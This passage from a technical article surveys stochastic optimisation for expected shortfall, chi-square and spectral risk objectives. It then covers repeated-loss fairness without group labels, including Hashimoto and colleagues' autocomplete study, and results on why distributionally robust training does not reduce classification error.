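3. Subtract the average of the two half-batch gradients from the whole-batch gradient, and divide by the probability of this j.
4. Add the worst-case gradient of the first ten examples, and move θ against the total.

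The difference in step 3 estimates how much the expected gradient changes when the batch size doubles. In the running example, doubling from 5 to 10 raises the expected objective by 4.58 − 4.29 = 0.29. Dividing by the probability of j corrects for how often each j is drawn, so on average the estimate equals the expected gradient of the largest batch, here 5,120 examples. A step uses only 100 examples on average, but the estimate still has the small bias of a batch of 5,120.

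This method adds noise because one step in 256 uses all 5,120 examples and multiplies its correction by 256. For expected shortfall and the chi-square penalty, the corrections shrink fast enough with batch size to limit the noise. For a chi-square ball they may not shrink fast enough, so Levy and colleagues use the penalised objective and search for the right λ at the same time.

### An adversary that samples hard examples

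Another approach treats training as a game. An adversary keeps a probability qᵢ for every training example and tries to raise the expected loss, while the model tries to lower it:

1. Draw a batch according to the adversary's probabilities.
2. Move θ against the plain average of the batch's gradients.
3. Raise the probability of each drawn example in proportion to its loss divided by its current probability.
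4. Move the probabilities back to the nearest point of the uncertainty set.

The division in step 3 compensates for drawing some examples more often than others. Hard examples are drawn more often instead of getting larger weights, so every gradient in the batch is useful. But the adversary learns about an example only by drawing it, so the upper bound on computation grows with the size of the dataset. Curi and colleagues developed a version for expected shortfall with a more elaborate sampler. Levy and colleagues point out that its exact form takes too much computation to be practical, and that the approximation used in practice has no proof of convergence.

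In their comparison, the adversary performed better than the batch method on digits but clearly worse on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They attribute this to the adversary's computation growing with the sum of the squared losses, which is small when the model classifies nearly everything correctly. Fewer than 100 training digits remained misclassified, compared with more than 100,000 photographs. The adversary is also harder to tune. If its step size is too large, training usually converges to a poor model instead of visibly diverging.

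### How many gradients are enough

The table shows how many gradient evaluations are enough to guarantee an expected objective within ε of the minimum, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The chi-square radius is r, and λ is the strength of the chi-square penalty. The guarantees assume that each example's loss is convex in θ, that losses and gradients are bounded, and that θ stays in a bounded region.

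| Method | Expected shortfall | Chi-square penalty | Chi-square ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| All N examples at every step | N/ε² | N/ε² | N/ε² |
| Threshold descent | 1/(α²ε²) | 1/(λ²ε²) | none |
| Adversarial sampling | N/ε² | none given | rN/ε² |
| Weights inside each batch | 1/(αε⁴) | 1/(λε³) | r/ε⁴ |
| Multilevel estimator | 1/(αε²) | 1/(λε²) | r/ε³ |
| Lower bound for any method | 1/(αε²) | 1/(λε²) | r/ε² |

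The last three rows do not depend on N or the number of parameters, so, as with empirical risk minimisation, a dataset ten times as large needs no more gradient evaluations for the same accuracy. Under additional smoothness conditions, batch weights reach the multilevel rate for expected shortfall and the chi-square penalty.

The lower bound contains the factor 1/α because tail losses are rare. Suppose a loss of 1 has probability α in one population and (1 − ε)α in another, and the loss is otherwise 0. The expected shortfalls are 1 and 1 − ε, but telling the populations apart takes about 1/(αε²) examples. The proof by Levy and colleagues builds a training problem from a similar pair of populations. For the chi-square ball, the gap between r/ε³ and r/ε² was still open when they published.

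### Tests on digits and ImageNet

Levy and colleagues tested these predictions on Duchi and Namkoong's digit task, with 600 typed images in the training data, and on ImageNet. For both, they trained only a linear classifier on features from a pretrained neural network. The next table shows how many passes through the data each method needed to get within 2% of the lowest training objective found, where one pass means N gradient evaluations.

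| Task and objective | Best batch size | All examples at every step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, expected shortfall at 0.02 | 115 | 1,035 | 9.0 |
| Digits, chi-square ball of radius 2 | 60 | 570 | 9.5 |
| Digits, chi-square penalty | 104 | 1,680 | 16.2 |
| ImageNet, expected shortfall at 0.1 | 9 | 245 | 27 |
| ImageNet, chi-square ball of radius 2 | 5 | 160 | 32 |
| ImageNet, chi-square penalty | 5 | 180 | 36 |

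The speedups of 9 to 36 times all come from computing the weights within each batch. The multilevel estimator has the better guarantee but was too noisy to reach the 2% target in the time allowed. With the chi-square penalty on ImageNet, training with batches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes on four processors, compared with 380 minutes for the full-batch method.

Batch sizes from 50 to 5,000 did about equally well in most runs, which is surprising given the size of the bias. Levy and colleagues measured the bias at the final models, and it was about as large as their theory predicts. They suspect that it is nearly the same for every model, and a constant bias would not change which model minimizes the objective. The bias can't be relied on to be this uniform for very small batches, and batches of ten never reached the target on digits with the chi-square penalty.

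On test data for digits, training with the new objectives lowered the loss on the worst combination of digit and image type by 17.5% to 27% compared with empirical risk minimisation, with little increase in the average loss. On ImageNet, it lowered the loss on the ten worst classes by only 5% to 10% and raised the average loss by up to 10%. The size of the uncertainty set was chosen using a validation set with subgroup labels, so the method still needed some labels.

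### Spectral objectives

Spectral objectives have the same kind of kink as expected shortfall. The kinks occur at every tie between ranks with different weights, because the two examples swap weights when their losses cross. The jump is large for expected shortfall, from 0 to 1/(αN), while weights that rise gradually with rank produce many small jumps.

Threshold descent still works for a mixture of a few expected shortfalls, with one threshold for each level. Half the mean plus half the expected shortfall at level 0.2 requires only one threshold. Pichler extends the threshold formula to all spectral measures, but the extended formula has many more variables.

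Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures*, avoid the batch bias by sorting the whole dataset from time to time. Their algorithm, LSVRG, works in rounds:

1. Compute and sort all N losses, and give each example the weight for its rank.
2. Save the current θ as a checkpoint, along with the weighted gradient of the whole dataset there.
3. For the rest of the round, keep the weights fixed. At each step, draw one example, take its gradient at the current θ minus its gradient at the checkpoint, multiply by N times its weight, and add the saved gradient.

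With fixed weights, this estimate is unbiased for the weighted average loss. As training converges, θ stays close to the checkpoint and each example's two gradients nearly cancel, so the noise decreases and the step size can stay constant.

Minimising with fixed weights can still make θ oscillate when the losses tie at the optimum. In the earlier two examples, with losses θ² and (θ − 10)², the larger loss is smallest at θ = 5. If all the weight is on the first example, minimising gives θ = 0. The second example then has the larger loss and gets all the weight, so θ moves to 10, and then back to 0 when the weight returns to the first example.

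To prove convergence, Mehta and colleagues smooth the objective by penalising the weights' squared distance from equal weights. With this penalty multiplied by 100, θ goes from 0 to 7.5, then to 3.75, halving its distance from 5 each round. With a multiplier of 50, θ would keep jumping between 0 and 10.

The theorem assumes convex losses with bounded gradients that change smoothly, plus a regulariser, (μ/2)‖θ‖², that keeps the parameters small. With enough smoothing, the expected distance to the minimum of the smoothed objective then halves after every fixed number of steps. For expected shortfall at 0.2, the required smoothing can add an error of up to 16g²/μ, where g is the largest possible gradient norm of an example. A model with every parameter at zero is already within g²/(2μ) of the original objective's minimum, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for that objective in this case.

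Without smoothing, the algorithm converged quickly on four small regression tasks when the objective was an extremile or used exponentially rising weights. For expected shortfall at level 0.5, it was no faster than the biased batch method, and the order of the losses was still changing after 64 passes through the data.

*SOREL* (Ge and Jiang, 2024) instead penalises sudden changes in the weights. Each round moves the weights towards the worst case, with a penalty on their distance from the previous round's weights. It then holds the weights fixed and improves θ by variance-reduced steps like those above, with a similar penalty on how far θ moves. Once the weights and θ stop changing, both penalties are zero, so they don't shift the minimum.

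Ge and Jiang make nearly the same assumptions as Mehta and colleagues but keep the original objective. They prove that the expected squared distance from SOREL's θ to the best θ falls as 1/K² after K rounds. Getting it below ε takes about 1/√ε rounds, which matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. This rate can't be compared directly with those in the table, where ε is a gap in the objective. Each round goes through all N examples, so the computation per round grows with the dataset. Ge and Jiang call SOREL the first stochastic algorithm with a convergence guarantee for spectral risks, although they also list earlier ones with a slower rate of 1/ε.

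The SOREL paper tested linear models on five regression datasets. SOREL reached the minimum in every setting, while LSVRG and its successor Prospect, both run without smoothing, often stopped short. The Prospect paper proves that a small amount of smoothing leaves the minimum unchanged if no two losses are equal there. That condition is hard to check in advance, and minimising the worst losses tends to make them equal.

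### What remains true for neural networks

The bounds on the bias and noise of batch gradients do not require convexity, so they also apply to neural networks. Computing the loss weights within each batch still gives an unbiased gradient of the batch objective, which is close to the true objective for large b. But the rates in the table and those for LSVRG and SOREL rely on convexity. Mehta and colleagues leave the non-convex case to future work, as do Ge and Jiang.

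A weaker guarantee holds if each example's loss has a gradient that changes smoothly with θ. Adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖² then makes every loss convex, and therefore the worst-case objective too. This limits how sharply the original objective can curve downwards, so standard subgradient methods can approach a nearly stationary point, where no small step reduces the objective much. Such a point may be far from the global minimum, and its worst-case loss can be high.

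Recent work has done more to widen the range of problems than to strengthen this guarantee. *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization* (2025) replaces the integral over quantiles with a finite grid and updates the model without batches. The method's error falls as k^(−4/7) in the number of steps k, and the method converges to a stationary point of the original objective as the grid becomes finer.

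*Distributed risk-averse optimization via CVaR* (2026) studies a network of computers that jointly minimise expected shortfall using only noisy loss values, not gradients. Its guarantees assume convexity. If each computer uses a fixed number of samples per step, they all converge to the same solution, but this solution minimises a smoothed sample objective rather than expected shortfall itself, with an error that depends on the sample size.

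## Unlabelled minority groups: a text autocomplete experiment

Chi-square training needs no group labels, which makes it attractive for online services that know little about their users. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) applied it to services that lose the users they serve badly. A speech recogniser, for example, may have high overall accuracy but make many errors on a minority accent. Some speakers with that accent stop using it, so the next version is trained on less of their data and may work even worse for those who remain. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification.

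### How retraining can shrink a group

In their model, group k has λ_k users with average loss R_k. A fraction ν(R_k) of them stays for the next round, where ν falls as the loss rises, and b_k new users arrive. The group's next size is

λ_k ν(R_k) + b_k.

The service retrains on whoever is there, without knowing the groups, the arrival numbers or ν.

Minimising the average loss can make a fair starting point unstable. Suppose the service estimates a single number θ under squared error. Half of its users have the value −1 and half have the value 1, both groups gain the same number of new users, and ν(x) = e^(−x). The best estimate is the mean, 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1, so they stay equal in size.

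Now suppose chance changes the shares to (1 + δ)/2 and (1 − δ)/2, for a small δ. The mean moves to −δ, and the losses become (1 − δ)² for the larger group and (1 + δ)² for the smaller. To first order, the larger group's retention rate rises by a factor of 1 + 2δ. The group is already 1 + δ times its normal size, so it retains 1 + 3δ times as many users as normal. After the new users arrive, the imbalance is 3δ/e, or about 1.10δ, so it doubles roughly every seven rounds while it is small.

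Hashimoto and colleagues give a general condition for K groups that start with equal sizes and equal losses R, under a strongly convex loss. The starting point is unstable if the largest eigenvalue of ∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ exceeds

K(1 − ν(R))/(−ν′(R)).

Here ∇L contains the gradient of each group's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The eigenvalue measures how strongly a change in the groups' shares affects their losses after the service refits the model. In the example, the gradients are 2 and −2 and the second derivative is 2, so the eigenvalue is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. This exceeds the threshold of 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, so the fair estimate is unstable.

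As the imbalance grows, the estimate approaches the larger group's value. That group's loss falls towards 0 and nearly all its users stay, while the smaller group's loss rises towards 4 and only 2% of its users stay each round. New arrivals prevent the smaller group from disappearing, but its share of the data tends to zero.

The instability depends on users staying long enough for an imbalance to accumulate. If ν(x) = e^(−2x), only 14% of users stay at a loss of 1. Most users in each round are then new arrivals, who are balanced between the groups, so an imbalance shrinks to 0.68 times its size each round. Under absolute error, no retention function can make the fair estimate stable, because the median jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the sizes differ.

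Other work on feedback between models and data also finds that the outcome depends on the details. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites results that retraining with smooth, strongly convex losses converges if the model has little influence on its data, though the result need not be fair. *Stay or Stray* (2026) shows that a recommender retains both of two groups if, roughly, their features differ enough for it to tell them apart. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), disparities arise over generations even when the groups start equal and the selection rules are fair, and they can return after the groups have reached parity.

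### A ball that contains every large enough group

As explained earlier, a group that makes up a fraction α of the users and does not overlap with the rest is at a chi-square distance of 1/α − 1 from the whole population. Groups can also overlap, since speakers of two dialects may write the same sentence, and the density ratio w can then take any value between 0 and 1/α. It follows that w² ≤ w/α, and since E[w] = 1,

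E[(w − 1)²] = E[w²] − 1 ≤ 1/α − 1.

A ball of radius 1/α − 1 therefore also contains overlapping groups with a share of at least α, and no smaller ball contains every group of that size.

Hashimoto and colleagues use the radius (1/α − 1)² instead. Their proof assumes that (w − 1)² is at most (1/α − 1)² everywhere, but (w − 1)² equals 1 where w = 0, which exceeds this bound if α is above one half. For instance, a non-overlapping group with 80% of the users is at distance 0.25, outside their radius of 0.0625. The mistake does not undermine the method, because the smallest of two or more groups has at most half of the users, and a ball large enough for the smallest group also contains the others.

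For smaller groups, their radius is valid but too large. At α = 0.2 it is 16 instead of 4, which is enough to protect every group with at least 1/17 of the users. The upper limit m + √(rV) rises from two standard deviations above the mean loss to four. In the running example, the worst-case expected loss rises from 5.2 to 6, which is the largest of the ten losses. The objective becomes more conservative than necessary, and the number of gradient evaluations in Levy and colleagues' guarantees for chi-square balls is four times as large.

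Their dual formula enlarges the ball again. For a chi-square ball of radius r, the factor in front of √E[(ℓ − η)₊²] should be √(1 + r), but they use √(1 + 2r). The 2 is correct only if the definition of the divergence includes a factor of one half, as Duchi and Namkoong's does, but theirs has no such factor. The formula still gives a valid upper bound, but it corresponds to a ball of twice the radius. At α = 0.2 the radius is effectively 32, eight times what is necessary, and the objective protects groups as small as 1/33 of the users.

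In practice, they minimise E[(ℓ − η)₊²] for a fixed threshold η and then search over η. The model for a given η does not depend on the constant, but a larger constant leads to a higher η, so more examples have losses below the threshold and do not affect training.

A bound on the loss in one round prevents amplification only if it also keeps the group's share of users from falling below α in the next. Suppose a service has 10,000 users and gains 1,000 per round, and no group retains more than 90% of its members. A minority makes up 20% of the users and 30% of the arrivals. If it retains 85% of its members, it has 1,700 + 300 = 2,000 users in the next round. There are at most 7,200 + 700 = 7,900 other users, so the minority's share is above 20%.

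Chi-square training guarantees this if its worst-case loss is low enough for 85% retention. Hashimoto and colleagues admit that their condition is hard to verify in practice because it depends on ν and the arrivals.

The first test of the method was a simulation with two groups of 1,000 users. One linear classifier was accurate for both groups, but the best classifier for one group alone was right only half the time on the other. With empirical risk minimisation, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, whereas it stayed at about 80% with chi-square training.

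### The autocomplete experiment

The second test used tweets in two dialects, which Hashimoto and colleagues call African-American English and Standard-American English. An earlier study had estimated the tweet writers' demographic groups. Hashimoto and colleagues trained bigram models, which predict the next word from the current one, on 366,361 tweets. They trained one model by empirical risk minimisation and one by chi-square training at each of five shares of African-American English (10%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%).

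They then recruited 1,000 paid users on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each combination of model and test dialect. Each user retyped ten tweets on an on-screen keyboard while one of the models suggested words. The researchers defined the retention rate as the proportion of users who said in a survey that they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The paper's appendix describes the satisfaction question as being about the paid task, but a figure caption there describes it as being about the suggestions.

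To simulate many rounds of retraining, the researchers interpolated these answers between the five dialect shares and applied the dynamics above. In the minority dialect, chi-square training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly in the majority dialect. With constant arrivals, a group's size settles at b/(1 − ν), so a lasting rise in retention from 0.7 to 0.85 would double that size.

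The researchers did not observe users leaving or a model being retrained on those who stayed. The users typed assigned tweets, whatever their own dialect, and answered a hypothetical question about future use. The samples were also small. With 50 answers, a retention rate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and a 15-point difference between two such samples is less than twice its standard error. Interpolation pools some of the answers, which reduces this noise. The experiment supports the claim that chi-square training can improve suggestions for a minority dialect, but the long-run effect on the user base depends on the assumed dynamics.

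The results for the minority dialect were better than Hashimoto and colleagues expected. Users' comments suggested that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, a preference missing from the training loss. The loss therefore only imperfectly predicts whether people stay. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) similarly argues that, on platforms that match users with each other, giving users a fair share of exposure improves retention only if that share happens to match what each of them needs to stay.

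### When the bound is loose

The bound is tight if losses differ between groups but hardly vary within them. Suppose two of ten users form a minority with a loss of 5 each, and the other eight have a loss of 0. The worst-case expected loss over a chi-square ball of radius 4 is then 5, which equals the minority's average loss.

Suppose instead that the two minority users each have a loss of 3, while two majority users have a loss of 5 and the other six have a loss of 0. The worst-case expected loss is still 5. The minority's average loss is 3 and the majority's is 1.25, but the worst distribution puts all its weight on the two majority users with a loss of 5. The minority therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, and training helps the group that is already better off. For classification errors the problem is more general, because the worst distribution can consist entirely of misclassified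 examples.

Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, crime or admissions. The people it protects may not be those who have suffered from historical and social biases. Mislabelled examples can also look like a minority with high losses.

A developer who has group labels can target the groups directly. *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) applies a coherent risk measure within each group and another across the groups' results, which penalises differences between the groups.

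### Later tests without group labels

The gains did not carry over reliably to other datasets. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, compared Hashimoto and colleagues' chi-square training with ordinary training and with their own method, ARL. The datasets covered income (Adult), law school admission (LSAC) and reoffending (COMPAS). The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table lists chi-square training twice, first with η chosen as Hashimoto and colleagues recommend and then with η chosen for the best overall AUC.

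| Dataset and group | Ordinary training | Chi-square, recommended η | Chi-square, η for overall AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, worst group | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Adult, smallest group | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| LSAC, worst group | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| LSAC, smallest group | 0.824 | 0.677 | 0.729 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS, worst group | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |
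| COMPAS, smallest group | 0.774 | 0.593 | 0.704 | 0.785 |

Chi-square training helped the smallest group in the Adult data but did much worse than ordinary training on the other two datasets. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

ARL trains a second model to predict, from features and labels, which examples are in regions where errors are common, and gives those examples more weight. Its weights therefore depend directly on features and labels, whereas the weights under a law-invariant objective depend on them only through the losses. This helps only if the features and labels reveal something about the groups. A linear model could predict race with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS, where ARL did not improve the worst group's AUC.

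The type of task matters too. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduces the variance of the losses while trying not to raise their average. This method uses no information about groups, and it produced considerable fairness gains in regression but usually none in classification.

Recent methods try to learn the groups instead of relying on losses alone. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports lower worst-group error on three regression datasets than other methods, including some that need no group labels. But its method uses sensitive attributes such as sex and race to find the groups, so it does not help a service that lacks this information.

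In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) divide people into groups by their features, without using sensitive attributes, and train a separate classifier for each group. They aim for each group to do at least as well with its own classifier as with a shared one or another group's. They report better results than methods with access to sensitive attributes. But the goal applies to the learned groups, so a demographic group spread across several of them could still do worse.

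A 2025 survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, still lists the weaknesses that Hashimoto and colleagues described. In it, Wang, Yin and colleagues warn that the worst-off group may consist mainly of misclassified examples, and that focusing on them can make a model sensitive to outliers without helping disadvantaged communities.

Methods that train without group labels may still need them to choose settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) selects models by worst-group accuracy on validation data for some of the methods it compares. Lahoti and colleagues point out that a developer with no demographic data has difficulty checking whether such a method has worked.

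## Classification judged by error rate

A classifier's error rate is the share of examples it gets wrong. Hu, Niu and colleagues proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018) that the classifier with the lowest error rate on the training distribution also has the lowest worst-case error rate over an f-divergence ball. They also argue that training with a smoother loss, as developers do in practice, does not avoid this result.

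### Why average error decides the ranking

The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so a classifier's error rate p determines the distribution of its loss. Any law-invariant measure of this loss is therefore a function of p. For a coherent measure, this function never decreases as p rises, because turning right predictions into errors cannot lower the loss on any example. A classifier with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest risk under every law-invariant coherent measure.

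For expected shortfall at α, the function is the smaller of p/α and 1. The variance of the zero-one loss is p(1 − p), so for a chi-square ball of radius r the function is p + √(rp(1 − p)) for p up to 1/(1 + r) and 1 for larger p. The table shows both functions when they are set to protect groups that make up at least a fifth of the data.

| Average error | Expected shortfall at 0.2 | Chi-square ball of radius 4 |
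|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 49% |
| 10% | 50% | 70% |
| 15% | 75% | 86% |
| 20% or more | 100% | 100% |

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the lowest average error among the classifiers is below α, minimising expected shortfall selects exactly the classifiers with that error. Otherwise, every classifier has an expected shortfall of 1.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples belong to a minority group. Classifier A makes 80 errors, all on the minority, and classifier B makes 10 errors on the minority and 90 on the rest. B has an error rate of 10% in both groups, while A is wrong on 80% of the minority. But A's overall error rate is 8% and B's is 10%, so no law-invariant coherent measure of the errors can rank B as better than A. Expected shortfall at 0.1, for example, is 0.8 for A and 1 for B, because B's worst tenth consists of its 100 errors, regardless of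 which group they come from.

Hu and colleagues' first theorem also shows that, with an f-divergence ball, two classifiers with different error rates have the same worst-case error only if it is 1. Because f is convex, some worst-case distribution gives all the errors one density ratio and all the correct predictions another. Suppose this distribution puts a total weight of s < 1 on the errors of a classifier with error rate p, and compare a classifier with a higher error rate p′. If p′ is at least s, any increase in the weight on its errors makes its worst-case error exceed s. If p′ is below s, putting weight s on its errors takes a smaller divergence than it did for the first classifier, so the ball also contains a distribution that puts more than s on them.

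The theorem holds for both the population and a finite sample. A developer who chooses regularisation strength by worst-case error on validation data will therefore make the same choice as one who uses average error, apart from ties.

### Surrogate losses with an unrestricted model

The zero-one loss has no useful gradient, so developers train with a surrogate, such as the logistic loss. In binary classification, the label y is 1 or −1, the model outputs a score s, and the margin ys is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), so it also depends on how confident the prediction is. Two models with the same error rate can have different distributions of logistic loss, so the argument above no longer applies.

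The second theorem makes four assumptions:

- The function f that defines the ball is differentiable.
- The model can be any measurable function of the input.
- The true distribution is known.
- The surrogate is classification-calibrated, meaning that an unrestricted model that minimises its average predicts the most probable label for every input. It must also depend only on the margin or, with several classes, treat all classes alike.

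The logistic, hinge, exponential and cross-entropy losses all meet the last condition. Under the theorem's conditions, a model with the lowest worst-case surrogate loss predicts the label that is most probable under the training distribution, for almost every input that has weight under the worst distribution.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose label A is more probable than label B for some input, but the model predicts B. Since the surrogate is calibrated, B must be more probable under the worst distribution, which must therefore have a higher density ratio on B than on A. But the model's loss is higher on A, because it predicts B. Moving some weight from B to A would raise the expected loss and bring the distribution closer to the original, so the distribution was not the worst.

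The restriction to inputs with weight matters because a model can minimize worst-case cross-entropy and still misclassify most inputs. Suppose a tenth of inputs have labels drawn uniformly from three classes, and the label of every other input is certain. A chi-square ball of radius 9 includes the distribution concentrated on that tenth, so no model can have a worst-case cross-entropy below log 3, or about 1.10. A model can reach this minimum while giving the true label probability 0.4 and a wrong label 0.6 on all the other inputs, because its loss there is only 0.92. It then misclassifies every input whose label is certain, which is 90% of the data, and most of the rest.

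The theorem also needs an exception for ties, which the proof overlooks. Suppose there are two labels, and the more probable one has probability 0.8 for every input. A KL ball of radius 0.23 contains a distribution under which both labels are equally likely for every input. The only model that minimizes the worst-case logistic loss then gives each label probability one half, so its choice of label is arbitrary.

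Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, proves a similar result for binary classification with the entropic risk at a fixed t, which is the objective used in tilted empirical risk minimisation. An unrestricted model that minimises this risk also has the lowest average error. The result does not cover expected shortfall, which ignores differences between losses below its threshold.

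### What changes when the model is restricted

A linear model often cannot predict the most probable label for every input, and different surrogates can then lead to different classifiers. An example from Holland has only two candidate models, which always make opposite predictions. With one choice of the example's numbers, the first model has a margin of 2 on 90% of the data and −4 on the other 10%. The second has margins of −2 and 4, respectively.

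The first model has a lower average logistic loss than the second (0.52 against 1.92) but a higher expected shortfall at 0.1 (4.02 against 2.13). Training with expected shortfall therefore selects the second model, which is wrong on 90% of the data. If the other 10% are a minority group, this choice reduces their error rate from 100% to zero and raises everyone else's from zero to 100%. So restricted models do allow trade-offs between groups, but no such trade improves a law-invariant measure of the errors if average error rises.

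Surrogate loss and error can also rank models differently under other uncertainty sets. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) proves that, with Wasserstein balls, the worst-case surrogate loss can be lower for a model with nearly the highest possible worst-case error than for a model with zero worst-case error.

### Robust training as ordinary training with a steeper loss

The third theorem of Hu and colleagues covers finite training sets and restricted models, including neural networks, as long as the model outputs a single score and the loss ℓ is differentiable. Any stationary point of the worst-case objective is then also a stationary point of the ordinary average of a steeper loss. A loss is steeper than ℓ if its derivative with respect to the score is h(ℓ) times the derivative of ℓ, where h is non-negative, non-decreasing and not constant.

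To prove this, we choose worst-case weights at θ that never decrease with the loss, as before, and that are equal for equal losses. The weight is then a non-decreasing function of the loss, and we use this function as h. The weighted gradient of the original loss equals the unweighted gradient of the steeper loss, so both are zero at the same θ.

For a KL ball, the weights are proportional to e^(tℓ). If t = 1 at the solution, the logistic loss becomes the exponential loss e^(−ys), up to a constant. An example with margin −3 then affects the score 20 times as strongly as one with margin 0, compared with 1.9 times under the logistic loss.

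If the original surrogate is convex, calibrated and margin-based, so is the steeper loss, provided that h is positive for an example with margin 0. This condition always holds for KL balls. Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training, like ordinary training, is a search for the best classifier for the training distribution, but is more sensitive to outliers.

The two methods may still return different classifiers. Calibration guarantees the lowest error only for an unrestricted model and unlimited data. With a linear model, the logistic and exponential losses can produce different classifiers, and either may have the lower error. The steeper loss also depends on the data and on the solution, so a developer can't specify it in advance and skip robust training.

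### Reweighting categories instead of examples

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the freedom to reweight every example separately. They instead divide the data into latent categories and let only the proportions of the categories change, keeping the distribution within each category fixed. The developer chooses the categories, which can be classes, subtypes of a class, or the times and places where the data were collected. Each training example needs a category label.

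Training then uses worst-case weights as before, but computes them from each category's average loss, within an f-divergence ball around the original proportions.

For a chi-square ball of small enough radius r, the worst-case error is the average error plus √r times the standard deviation of the error rates across categories. In the earlier example with a minority of 100, a radius of 0.5 gives a worst-case error of 25% for classifier A and 10% for classifier B. B now ranks above A because the measure depends on how the errors are distributed across the categories.

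Tests of this method used linear models on eight datasets, with cross-entropy loss and a KL radius of 0.5. The baselines were ordinary training and a KL ball that reweights each example separately. In one set of tests, the categories were the classes themselves. The other set merged classes into broader ones and used the original classes as categories. The table gives test error rates in percent, averaged over 50 random splits. The last three columns give the worst case over changes in the category proportions.

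| Dataset | Average: ordinary | Average: examples | Average: categories | Worst case: ordinary | Worst case: examples | Worst case: categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classes as categories** | | | | | | |
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| fourclass | 24.0 | 25.7 | 27.2 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
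| 20newsgroups | 28.9 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| **Subclasses as categories** | | | | | | |
| 20newsgroups | 19.0 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 31.1 |
| satimage | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| letter | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
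| MNIST | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

Reweighting examples raised the average error in all 12 tests, so by the first theorem it did not lower the worst-case error over its own ball either. It lowered the worst-case error over category shifts in only two tests. Each method did best on its own objective when measured by cross-entropy, so the optimisation had worked, but lowering the worst-case cross-entropy did not reduce errors.

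Reweighting categories gave the lowest worst-case error in 11 of the 12 tests, but the tests used the same categories and radius as training. Average error sometimes rose a lot. On the letter dataset with subclasses, it nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%, while worst-case error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%. This trade-off is worthwhile only if the developer has good reason to expect such a shift in category proportions.

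### Gains that the theorems allow

Many published gains are consistent with these results because the studies did not use a law-invariant measure of errors. Duchi and Namkoong's digit experiment measured errors on typed images separately, and a linear classifier on fixed features could gain accuracy on one type of image by losing it on another. Hashimoto and colleagues measured users' satisfaction with autocomplete. The theorems also do not explain the poor results Lahoti and colleagues found for chi-square training, which they measured by how well models ranked examples within groups.

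The zero-one argument does not apply to regression or to classification with unequal costs. In regression, two models with the same average loss can have different tails. Training with a steeper loss can then reduce the worst-case loss the developer cares about, although Hu and colleagues warn that outliers can have an extreme effect. For classification, suppose a missed disease costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. A classifier that misses the disease in 1% of cases has the same average cost, 0.1, as one that raises a false alarm in 10%, but its expected shortfall at 0.05 is 2 rather than 1.

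Surrogate losses also change predicted probabilities, and this can matter even when the predicted class stays the same. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give an example with two classes whose true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With the threshold in the expected-shortfall formula fixed at 0.5, the best prediction under log-loss is about 0.61 and 0.39. If the second class is a disease and a doctor treats patients whose predicted risk is above 0.3, a patient with a true risk of 0.2 is now treated. That may be sensible caution, but the prediction overstates the patient's risk.

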